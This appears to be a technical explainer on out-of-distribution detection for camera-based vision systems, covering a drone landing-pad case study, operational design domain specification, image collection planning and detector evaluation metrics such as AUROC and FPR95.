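# Out-of-distribution detection for camera images: defining normal input with data from the place of use

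## What the detector does and the terms needed to follow it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data behind a machine-learning system. For cameras, the *detector* is usually a second program that runs beside a vision model. The vision model, or *monitored model*, classifies an image, draws boxes around objects or labels every pixel. The detector checks whether the image resembles images that engineers collected beforehand, and raises an alarm if it does not. Engineers want this check because a vision model returns an output for any image, including images unlike anything in its training data. One way to build a detector is to collect *in-domain data*, meaning images from the place of use under the conditions the system should handle, and use them to define what counts as normal.

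### A camera over a landing pad

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the German Aerospace Center. Before an air taxi lands, a downward-facing camera films the landing pad and a neural network draws a box around every person in view. If anybody is there, the landing has to stop. The team tested this with a six-rotor drone over the airfield at Cochstedt, using mannequins in place of people. They monitored YOLOv7-tiny, a small object-detection network they had trained on HERIDAL, a public set of aerial photographs of people in wilderness, and on frames from earlier flights.

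They also wrote an *operational design domain* (ODD), a statement of the conditions under which the network should work: 20 to 50 metres above the ground, no faster than 10 metres per second, the camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and the drone inside a marked area. They then deliberately went outside these limits, flying as high as 80 metres and as fast as 15 metres per second, and tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The network found 51% of the people in 587 hand-labelled images from the flights, and 87% in the images taken within the limits. Missing a person is much worse than a false detection, because the aircraft then lands automatically with somebody on the pad. A false detection prevents a landing, but the aircraft can hover, try again or go elsewhere.

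All of those flights took place in good daylight. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) gives a fair idea of the effect of dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three person-finding models of quite different design on clear daylight images from HERIDAL and a second rescue dataset, then artificially darkened the test images. On the clear images, every model found at least 74% of the people. With the light cut to less than a twentieth, which they describe as a dim dusk exposure, none of the three found anyone in either dataset. One found nobody in HERIDAL even at a third of the original light. On 300 real night photographs, one of the models found 2 of 759 people, but these were city scenes under artificial light, so darkness is probably not the only cause.

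Something on the lens can cause similar problems. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* reports a 2026 experiment with a vehicle camera in December rain. The model detected a pedestrian 8.3% of the time without the air-pressure system and 41.6% of the time when the system was clearing the rain.

When a model misses a person, it draws no box and so gives no confidence figure for the operator to distrust. The operator sees a frame with no boxes, just as when the pad is clear. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent. The phrase "confidently wrong" better describes some classifiers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that classifiers built from a very common type of unit almost always give high-confidence predictions on inputs far from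 their training data.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model's own confidence as the alarm. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five models on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. At night, overall accuracy fell by 50 to 63%. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For DETR, a transformer-based model, the gap grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. For the YOLO models it stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Yet the smallest of them, YOLOv8n, found only about a quarter of the people at night, when its gap was 0.014. Calibration error covers only the boxes a model draws, so it doesn't count the people the model misses. This is a reason to check the image itself.

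### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a number s(x), called the *anomaly score*, for each image x. A higher score means the image is less like the collected data, though some papers use the opposite sign. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) > t, where t is a cut-off called the *threshold*.

On the last landing-pad flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty, blurred camera. One of the measures they computed for each image was the share of pixels that lie on an edge. This share was at most 0.01 in the taped images and at least 0.1 in the comparison images. If the anomaly score is one minus this share, every taped image scores at least 0.99 and every comparison image at most 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups.

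This example is about as easy as the problem gets, because three layers of tape blur the image heavily and whoever picks 0.95 has already looked at the taped images. In real use, engineers normally have to set the threshold from a *calibration set*, which is a set of normal images held back for this purpose alone. A faint smear could easily score in the gap between the normal and taped images. The detector will miss the smear if the threshold is too high and raise *false alarms*, which are alarms on normal images, if it is too low.

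### In-distribution images and the two kinds of shift

An image is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the collected reference images. An example might be a view of the landing pad from 40 metres at noon, showing bare concrete with two people on it. An image from any other distribution is OOD.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines distribution shift formally. Let X be the image and Y the correct answer for it. There is no shift when the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same in use as in training. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images P(X) changes, but P(Y | X), the relation between image and answer, does not. For example, fog over the pad changes the image, but the correct answer for a person in it is still "person". Under *semantic shift*, the relation changes, typically because the image shows something the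 training labels do not cover. The paper's example is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, and the equivalent over the pad could be a deer. *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD* (Keser et al.) uses similar examples, fog and unfamiliar animals, to illustrate a monitor for self-driving cars.

"Semantic shift" more commonly refers to unknown kinds of object. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call an unknown kind of object a "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known kinds that look or behave oddly, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the model was trained only on people in summer clothes.

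Calling a single image OOD is imprecise, because a distribution describes a population of images, and nobody can tell for certain from one image which population it came from. Low sun glaring off wet concrete may occur on only a few mornings a year and still be normal for the site. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that an outlier may lie in a sparse region of the training distribution, with no shift having occurred. The anomaly score measures only how unusual an image is, so some false alarms on rare normal images are to be expected.

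### Operating conditions, distribution and correctness

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that discussions of monitoring tend to treat as one, and assigns a different kind of monitor to each.

| Question | What the monitor examines | A "no" over the landing pad |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system within its stated operating conditions (ODD)? | Altitude, speed, position and the like, against fixed rules | The drone is at 80 metres |
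| Does the image resemble the collected data (OOD)? | The image, against the distribution of reference images | There is tape over the lens |
| Will the monitored model get this image right (model scope)? | The model's internal signals or its output | A person stands on the pad and the model draws no box |

The *model scope* is the set of all inputs on which a particular model is correct. It is theoretical, because finding its boundary would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image. A monitor can only look for signs that an input is outside the scope.

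The answers can differ for the same image. The taped flight stayed within the limits on altitude, speed and angle, at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, but its images were plainly abnormal. When Dario and colleagues checked the public training set for a runway-finding model against their own stated conditions, only 64% of the images complied, so an image could match that set very well and still fall outside the ODD. They removed the non-compliant images before training. The model's output can also be wrong when an image passes both checks. In their runway experiment, 12.7% of the test images passed both an ODD monitor and an OOD monitor, and the model still got them wrong.

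Unfamiliar images can also be harmless. Mahin and colleagues trained five models without any fog images, and three of them scored no worse overall in fog than in clear weather, although all five lost some accuracy on people. A detector that defined normal input by the clear-weather training data would have raised alarms on many images that the models handled well.

Researchers draw different lessons from this. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be tested by how many wrong predictions it catches, whatever distribution the images came from. Li and colleagues object that many methods called OOD detection rely on a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Such a method measures the classifier's doubt between "cat" and "dog", which is a poor guide to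 whether the picture shows either. Dario and colleagues don't count any method that reads the monitored model's features or outputs as OOD detection. Both criticisms seem right. A detector built from in-domain data addresses the distribution question, but engineers have to measure separately whether its alarms also prevent errors.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Papers on detectors report their results mostly as two numbers. An example with five normal images and five OOD images, all with invented scores, shows how both work.

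| Normal image | Score | OOD image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pad, noon | 1 | Deer on the pad | 5 |
| Two people, noon | 2 | Thin smear on the lens | 6 |
| Light cloud | 3 | Dusk | 8 |
| Long afternoon shadows | 4 | Fog | 9 |
| Wet concrete | 7 | Tape over the lens | 10 |

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random OOD image scores as stranger than a random normal one. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of normal images flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of OOD-normal pairs in which the OOD image scores higher. Five images of each sort make 25 pairs. The OOD image has the higher score in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The two exceptions are the deer and the smear, each paired with the wet concrete. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.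 One standard method did poorly, reaching 0.537, when Li and colleagues tried to recognise pictures of dogs using the internal features of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of normal images pass, and measures the share of OOD images that also pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because the convention treats "normal" as the positive answer. A lower FPR95 is better. With only five normal images, all five have to pass to reach 95%, so the threshold has to be 7, the score of the wet concrete. Two of the five OOD images, the deer and the smear, then pass too, so the FPR95 is 40%.

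The same detector has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses two abnormal images in five at the threshold used for FPR95. If just one image, the wet concrete, had scored 4.5 instead of 7, the AUROC would be 1 and the FPR95 zero. Real test sets are much larger, so single images change the results less, but AUROC still averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and FPR95 still depends heavily on the few strangest normal images. The 95% is also not a recommended setting. It means a false alarm on one normal image in twenty, or about 45 a minute at the 15 frames per second that the landing-pad network could process.

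Both numbers also depend on which OOD images the tester chose. If two more foggy scenes replaced the deer and the smear, the same toy detector would look flawless.

How far to trust a detector built from in-domain data therefore depends on two questions. The first is how well a finite collection of images can define normal input for a particular place, given that the weather there varies more than any collection can cover. The second is how well that definition holds up when someone chooses the input to defeat it, for example by altering an image until its score falls below the threshold while the monitored model still gets it wrong. Tests on fog and dusk cannot answer the second question, because nobody chooses those conditions to evade the detector.

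## Specifying the operating conditions and collecting images that cover them

A team has to decide which conditions the images should cover before collecting them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, note that the operational design domain (ODD) of a complex autonomous system is often incompletely formalised, leaving the collected data as its only full expression. Such a collection is hard to audit because images that are the only definition of the operating conditions cover those conditions automatically, so a missing season or type of weather never shows up as a gap.

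Alternatively, engineers can write down the conditions before collecting images. They list the parameters that affect the image, give each a range, and state which ranges depend on one another. They then turn the list into a collection plan and check the finished collection against it.

### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

Aviation has detailed guidance on this. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD as the conditions in which a particular "AI/ML constituent" is "specifically designed to function as intended". The constituent is the part of the system that contains the model. EASA calls the conditions under which the whole system works the operational domain (OD). The ODD is usually narrower than the OD. The landing-pad team at the German Aerospace Center wrote down both.

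| Parameter | Whole aircraft (OD) | Person-finding network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | Up to 45 degrees | Up to 10 degrees |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping marked areas on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

Torens and colleagues chose the ODD limits based on their training data and engineering judgement. Height determines how many pixels a person covers. Speed matters because fast flight can blur the image, and the angle limit allows for a drone's tilt when it accelerates or brakes. The marked areas keep the background plain. If grass, trees, streets and cars come into view, the network needs a wider range of training images.

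A limit is only useful in operation if the system can measure the parameter, which can take some work even for height. The drone's satellite receiver gave altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the team subtracted the terrain elevation, taken from a map, to get height above the ground. "Good weather" is not a number, and no sensor measures it. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, have to be defined in words, and asks subject experts to review them. It also suggests adding camera parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some words can instead be replaced with physical quantities. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, give the example of translating times of day into ranges of illuminance, the amount of light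 falling on a surface.

The range for one parameter may also depend on the value of another. Suppose the camera over the pad needs an exposure of 2 milliseconds at noon and 8 milliseconds at dusk. At 10 metres per second, the drone moves 2 centimetres during the noon exposure and 8 centimetres during the one at dusk. If the network works with at most 2 centimetres of blur, the speed limit at dusk has to be 2.5 metres per second. A list that allows any speed up to 10 metres per second at any time of day would then include conditions that the network cannot handle.

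EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits in both range and distribution. The range is a fixed rule, such as "between 20 and 50 metres". The distribution is how often each value occurs. Suppose 95% of the collected images come from about 40 metres and very few from below 25. A frame from 22 metres passes the range rule, but the collection holds little evidence about frames like it. A whole morning of such frames would be a clear change in distribution, even though every frame is within range. The landing-pad team covered distribution with image measurements such as brightness.

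### Two tests of operating limits

The German team made twelve test flights in the first week of October 2022 and collected 6,993 images. The 587 labelled images were a random sample of these and contained 684 mannequins. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. Keeping only images within the limits on height, speed and angle raised precision, the share of the network's boxes that were correct, from 0.74 to 0.96. Recall, the share of people found, rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

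This is a large improvement from three simple rules, but the flight plan limits what the result shows. Six flights were planned to stay within the limits, all at 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Five were at 40 metres, and one was at 20 metres with a last leg at 30. The flights outside the limits were mostly far outside, and no flight was planned at 50 metres, at 8 metres per second or with a tilt of 7 degrees. The test therefore shows that the network works much better well inside the limits than well outside them, but it doesn't show that the limits are in the right place. Because the team reports the out-of-limit images together, it is also unclear which of the three rules contributed most to the improvement.

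A second test gave a much weaker result. Dario and colleagues defined the ODD of their runway-finding model by a "landing cone", a set of limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Among other things, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. They applied these limits to 2,212 test images. From their figures, the model was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the cone and about 20% of those inside. Rejecting the images outside the cone would have discarded a fifth of the total and barely changed the error rate among the rest.

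This is probably because the cone describes a realistic landing and is not based on the model's performance. Enforcing such limits can still make sense, since an aircraft outside the cone is not making the approach the system is meant to support. But a sensible operating limit may not be the point at which the model starts to fail.

### The standards, most of them unfinished

EASA's 2024 paper, Issue 02, is guidance, not regulation. EASA (2026) has released a Proposed Issue 03, open for comments until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to operations in which the human user may be absent. EASA published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, as listed in its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI,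 written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework in the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The matching industry standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027.

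Road vehicles have had published documents for longer. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, under the headings of scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the road approach as based on scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and proposes defining an aviation ODD through the data that a model may encounter. The data-based approach is a better fit for a detector that learns from images, though the road vocabulary is easy to reuse.

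None of this specifies exactly what an engineer should collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on deriving requirements for the model and its data from assumptions about the whole system.

### From a list to a collection plan

A collection plan divides each range into bands, and each combination of bands is a *cell*. Suppose the landing pad has to work day and night, all year. The plan might have four times of day (dawn, midday, dusk and night), five weather states (clear, overcast, rain, fog and snow) and six viewpoint bands (three bands of height times two of camera tilt). That makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells.

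A single flight can pass through all six viewpoint bands in a few minutes, but it normally covers only one time of day and one kind of weather. The plan therefore needs at least 20 flights, one for each combination of time and weather.

The schedule matters. If the team flew 20 times at random, and all 20 combinations were equally likely, each combination would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never coming up, so about seven would be missing. After 60 random flights, one would probably still be missing. Real weather makes some combinations much more likely than others, so random flying would leave more gaps, mostly in the rare combinations.

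If something prevents the operator from flying in fog at night, for example, the team can drop six of the 120 cells. If the team can't cover the full grid, it can start with a subset that contains every *pair* of values, so that each weather state, for instance, appears with every height and with every tilt. Thirty well-chosen cells are enough for that here. The other 90 have no images, however, so the team may miss a problem that appears only when snow, dusk and a tilted camera occur together.

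The main difficulty is the number of parameters, because each one multiplies the number of cells to cover. Adding four seasons and two camera units turns 120 cells into 960. Wider bands reduce the number of cells but can hide gaps. For example, if "night" is a single band, images taken only under a full moon would fill it, even though the collection would have no images of darker nights.

EASA asks for both completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole ODD, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the right distribution. These goals conflict. If fog is present for 3% of the operating hours, a fifth of the images in an evenly filled grid still show fog. A collection in natural proportions would have very little fog, and possibly none at dawn with a tilted camera. The simplest solution is probably to collect two sets of images. The team fills the grid deliberately to give the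 detector examples of every condition, and separately records ordinary operation, without selecting images, to learn how common each condition is. The second set is the better source for a calibration set because the false-alarm rate in use depends on the natural proportions.

### Counting flights instead of frames

Twenty ten-minute flights at 15 frames per second produce 180,000 images, but for most questions about coverage the sample size is 20, the number of flights. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and all frames from one flight share the same weather, light and dirt on the lens.

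Suppose some condition, such as frost on the pad, does not appear in any of the 20 flights. If frost occurs in a fraction p of all flights, the chance that 20 independent flights all miss it is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is about 0.14. So the team can be 95% confident only that frost occurs in fewer than about 14% of flights. A condition present one day in eight could still be absent from the whole collection. The same calculation applies to 20 drives in a car.

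| Independent flights or drives without the condition | The condition may still occur in up to (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 180,000 frames are not independent, so the same formula does not apply to them. It would give about one frame in 60,000, but that figure is meaningless because recording the same 20 flights at twice the frame rate would halve it.

For properties that vary somewhat within a flight, a standard correction from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images, m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between images from the same flight. If ρ is 0.5, 20 flights with 1,000 images each are equivalent to about 40 independent images. If ρ is 1, as it is for the season or the camera unit, they are equivalent to 20. If all 20 flights took place in the same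 foggy week, the effective sample size may be even smaller, because the flights are not independent of each other.

The same problem affects how engineers divide the data. LARD, the public runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used, contains many images of each runway. A random split would have put near-copies of the same view into both the training and validation parts, making the validation result too good. They therefore assigned whole runways to one part or the other, with 6,410 images from 22 runways for training and 1,458 images from five runways for validation. Five runways are so few that, by the formula above, a feature absent from all of them, such as an unusual surface, could still occur on 45% of runways. Their test set is much better in this respect, with 2,212 images from 79 other runways. For a fixed site, the equivalent is to hold back whole flights or days rather than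 individual frames.

### Checking the collection against the list

The LARD audit shows why engineers should check a dataset even when it seems to match the task. Dario and colleagues required clear daylight and a fully visible, properly marked runway, with the aircraft inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met these conditions. Using the full dataset to define normal input would have included 4,344 images from positions where the system was not meant to work.

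Even this audit covered only part of the ODD. LARD includes the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but no information on weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could check little beyond the landing cone. Weather, illuminance, camera serial number and lens condition are easiest to record during collection, because people who add these labels later have to guess them from the image.

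Stefani and colleagues give a complete procedure for this kind of audit and apply it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The steps are easy to follow because VerticalCAS takes a few numbers as input instead of camera images.

The first step is to merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They skipped this for VerticalCAS, which has only five parameters. Next they look for dependencies between parameters and turn them into rules that remove cells. The aircraft in their scenarios can change height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a vertical gap of 100 feet or less counts as a near-collision. With 10 seconds left before the closest approach, a near-collision is therefore possible only if the gap is now less than about 100 + 10 × 53 = 630 feet, so all cells with a larger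 gap at 10 seconds can be removed. From about 26 seconds upwards, the rule removes nothing, because the aircraft have time to come within 100 feet of each other even from the largest gap in the ODD, 1,500 feet.

A second rule removes cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. This rule seems less well justified than the first, since a descending aircraft can level off or climb again. Together the rules cut the number of cells from 192,000 to 76,416.

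They then counted how many of these cells contained at least one data point from earlier simulations. Only 2,001 cells (2.6%) did, even though the earlier data had 1.97 million rows. A low figure was expected because those simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a large dataset can still leave most cells empty. The audit also lists the empty cells, so engineers can turn them into new scenarios, run these, and repeat the count until no gaps remain.

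Physical constraints accounted for only a small part of the reduction. The grid fell from 55,296,000 cells to 192,000 because Stefani and colleagues treated two of the five parameters as if each had a single value. They did so because the other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios and the system's previous advice doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But it is tempting to shrink any grid by leaving out an awkward parameter, and for a camera that parameter is often the season.

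The second is that a cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point. Stefani and colleagues say this shows only that somebody tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there. The evidence is even weaker for images, because "rain at dusk, 30 to 40 metres" describes a huge variety of pictures. EASA similarly says that it is impossible to codify every possible background. A stricter rule would require images from, say, three separate flights in each cell. That still wouldn't guarantee that the images cover the variety within the cell, so the grid works best for finding obvious gaps.

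### What large driving collections contain

Public driving datasets give an idea of what happens when images are collected without a grid. BDD100K, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, has 100,000 dashboard-camera clips of 40 seconds each, from more than 50,000 independent rides in the United States, an unusually large number. These are the weather and time-of-day labels on its 69,863 labelled training images.

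| Weather label | Images | Time label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 37,344 | Daytime | 36,728 |
| Overcast | 8,770 | Night | 27,971 |
| Snowy | 5,549 | Dawn or dusk | 5,027 |
| Rainy | 5,070 | Undefined | 137 |
| Partly cloudy | 4,881 | | |
| Foggy | 130 | | |
| Undefined | 8,119 | | |

Night is well covered, but only one image in 537 has the fog label. The fog images are spread over day, night and twilight, so some combinations of fog and time of day can hardly contain more than a handful. More than a tenth of the images have no usable weather label, which would weaken any audit.

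Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool built the ACDC dataset in 2021 for these conditions. It has 4,006 images, with about 1,000 each for fog, rain, snow and night. This fixes the shortage of fog images, but each image belongs to a single category, so a user cannot tell from the category counts how many of the night images also show rain.

Neither collection can define normal input for a particular site. If a team fills its fog cells with images of foggy streets from another city, the detector also learns to treat that city's streets and the other team's cameras as normal. Images from elsewhere are more useful for testing the monitored model, or as a reminder of which conditions an unplanned collection is likely to miss.

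### Faults that a full grid can hide

A collection that fills every cell can still define normal poorly, often because all the images come from one camera. Units of the same model differ slightly in focus, colour and noise, and a detector may learn one unit's characteristics as part of normal input. After a technician replaces the camera, every image may differ slightly from what the detector learned. EASA lists both data from a single source and a change of camera between design and operation as sources of bias. The landing-pad team made such a change when it replaced its small Raspberry Pi camera with an industrial one before the 2022 flights, while the network's training data included images from earlier flights.

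Season causes a similar problem. All twelve landing-pad flights took place in one week of October, so their images contain no snow, summer haze or high midsummer sun. Collecting for a year solves this only partly, because one winter may not represent others.

Abnormal images can also get into the "normal" data. If the lens had a smear on one of 20 flights and nobody noticed, 5% of the images show the smear, and the detector may learn to accept it. Someone should therefore review the images, or at least those that differ most from the rest. But EASA warns of errors that arise when people remove "presupposed outliers". For example, a hurried reviewer can mistake low sun glaring off wet concrete for a fault. If the reviewer deletes those images, the detector will probably raise an alarm every morning that the glare appears. A reasonable rule is to delete an image only for a cause the reviewer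 can name, such as a smear, a loose mount or a corrupted file, and to keep images that are merely odd. Deciding whether a rare condition that stays in the collection should count as normal is a separate step.

### Rendered and generated weather

Images of rare conditions are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so teams often use synthetic images. EASA allows synthetic data to supplement incomplete real data. It is stricter about the test set, which should ideally be real, with synthetic images where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of safe flight.

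Rendering is most useful for varying the viewpoint. The LARD training images come from Google Earth Studio, which produces views of real places from satellite and aerial imagery. The dataset's makers used it to place a virtual camera at a chosen distance and angle from a runway without flying there. The same approach could produce images of a landing pad for all six viewpoint bands in an afternoon.

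Weather is harder to cover. One simple method is to alter existing images. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to their test images, each at three strengths. This gives good control because the scene stays the same while the strength of the effect changes. But real fog thickens with distance, and a program that adds fog to a flat image cannot reproduce this without data on how far away everything is. Real rain also makes the ground shiny, leaves drops on the lens and changes what people wear. A full simulator or an image-generating model can add some of these effects, but only those that its makers programmed or its training images contained.

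Rendered and real images differ enough to affect a model even when no weather is simulated. Dario and colleagues left out the real footage in LARD's test data because their model had learned only from synthetic images and would have needed adapting. The difference is a bigger problem for a detector than for most models, because a detector is meant to flag images that don't resemble the collected ones. If all of its fog images are rendered, it may flag real fog. It may also learn to accept the renderer's artifacts as normal.

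A team can test for this by training a simple classifier to tell rendered fog from real fog. If the classifier succeeds easily, the rendered images are not a substitute. The concept paper describes a similar but more general check, in which a function estimates how likely a dataset is to be in-distribution. The function must give high values for data known to be in-distribution and low values for data known not to be. The fog test needs some real foggy images from the site, and by the arithmetic above they should come from several separate days. Artificial weather can therefore reduce the number of flights in fog but can't replace them all, and the team can't use it to learn how often fog occurs at the site.

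## Deciding which variations count as normal

A team that has collected images at dusk, in rain and in low sun still has to decide which of these conditions the detector should accept as normal. If the team defines normal input by clear midday images alone, the detector will raise an alarm every evening and every time it rains. Accepting every condition in the collection makes some faults harder to catch, because a smear on the lens can look like thin fog, and a half-covered lens at noon may be about as bright as dusk. A wider definition of normal therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed faults, and the severity of this tradeoff depends a lot on how the detector represents the different conditions.

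### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed that a detector should judge images by content, accepting familiar things in unfamiliar light, style or viewpoint and flagging only unfamiliar things. They noted that earlier researchers had either left such covariate-shifted images out of their tests or treated them as OOD.

In one test by Yang and colleagues, a classifier was trained on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, and the detector had to flag images of letters and clothing in a similar style. A standard detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), gives an image a high anomaly score when the classifier has little confidence in its top prediction. With only MNIST digits as normal images, its AUROC was 0.888 for the letters and 0.994 for the clothing. When photographed house numbers and digits from another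 handwriting collection were added to the normal images, the AUROC fell to 0.325 and 0.397. Both values are worse than guessing, meaning that a random letter or item of clothing usually got a lower anomaly score than a random normal digit.

They also found that the original test had been so easy because a detector could do almost perfectly on it with hardly any information about what the images showed. They built a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These numbers mostly reflect contrast and texture and carry little information about shapes. On the original test, this score reached 0.998 for the letters and 0.999 for the clothing, slightly better than any of the standard detectors.

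Their own method, SEM, measures how typical an image is in the network's last layer and subtracts how typical its style is. It reached 0.967 for the letters with the extra digits included. But because it ignores style, it can miss anomalies that differ from normal images mainly in style. In the original test, SEM scored only 0.773 on photographs of textures, while MSP scored 0.993.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They expanded the set of normal images to include artificially corrupted photographs, images in other styles and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Below, "near" OOD images are hard to tell from normal images, and "far" ones are easier. GradNorm computes its score from the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with those of the training images.

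| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC, ordinary test | Near-OOD AUROC, full-spectrum test | Far-OOD AUROC, ordinary test | Far-OOD AUROC, full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GradNorm | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SHE | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Most detectors lost more than 0.10 on the near images. MOS, which sorts the categories into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 0.73 to 0.66.

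More varied training images recovered part of the loss. AugMix, a method that adds altered copies of the training images, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test from 0.61 to 0.70 but left its far-OOD AUROC at 0.83. PixMix, another such method, cut GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC from 0.83 to 0.70. So variety helped with subtle anomalies but sometimes made obvious ones harder to detect. However, these experiments retrained the classifier, so they did not test the effect of using more varied reference images with an unchanged network.

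A similar trade-off applies to how tightly a classifier packs the features of each class together. Tighter packing helps OOD detection but makes the classifier worse at handling shifted images, according to a finding by Harun and colleagues cited in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025).

### Results from 2026

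Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested detectors on normal and OOD images under the same corruption, much as fog would cover both the landing pad and a deer on it. They used 15 corruption types at the highest severity. Detectors that compare an image with stored statistics of the clean training images did worst. On ImageNet, the average AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.76 to 0.38. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the training average relative to their usual spread, fell from 0.81 to 0.26. MSP, which stores no such statistics, fell only from 0.87 to 0.73.

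This matters because a detector built from in-domain data also relies on stored statistics. But the reference images in this experiment contained none of the corruptions. Also, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the same two detectors fell only to 0.65 and 0.59. The result seems to support covering the expected conditions in the reference set more than it supports avoiding stored statistics.

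Progress on full-spectrum tests has been uneven. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a method that only matched most comparable ones on the ImageNet versions of these tests. A variant of ASH, a method already in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, did best there.

### Limits of deciding by content

Researchers still disagree about whether covariate-shifted images should count as normal. *COOkeD* (2025) counts them as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should flag them because they can make the network unreliable. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses ImageNet-R as OOD data, while Zhang and colleagues count it as normal, so flagging its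 images is correct in the first evaluation and a false alarm in the second.

Zhang and colleagues' figures give some support for flagging shifted images. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76% of the ordinary test images, but on only 54% of the combined set once they added shifted images. Many of the alarms counted as false in the full-spectrum test may therefore have been on images that the classifier got wrong.

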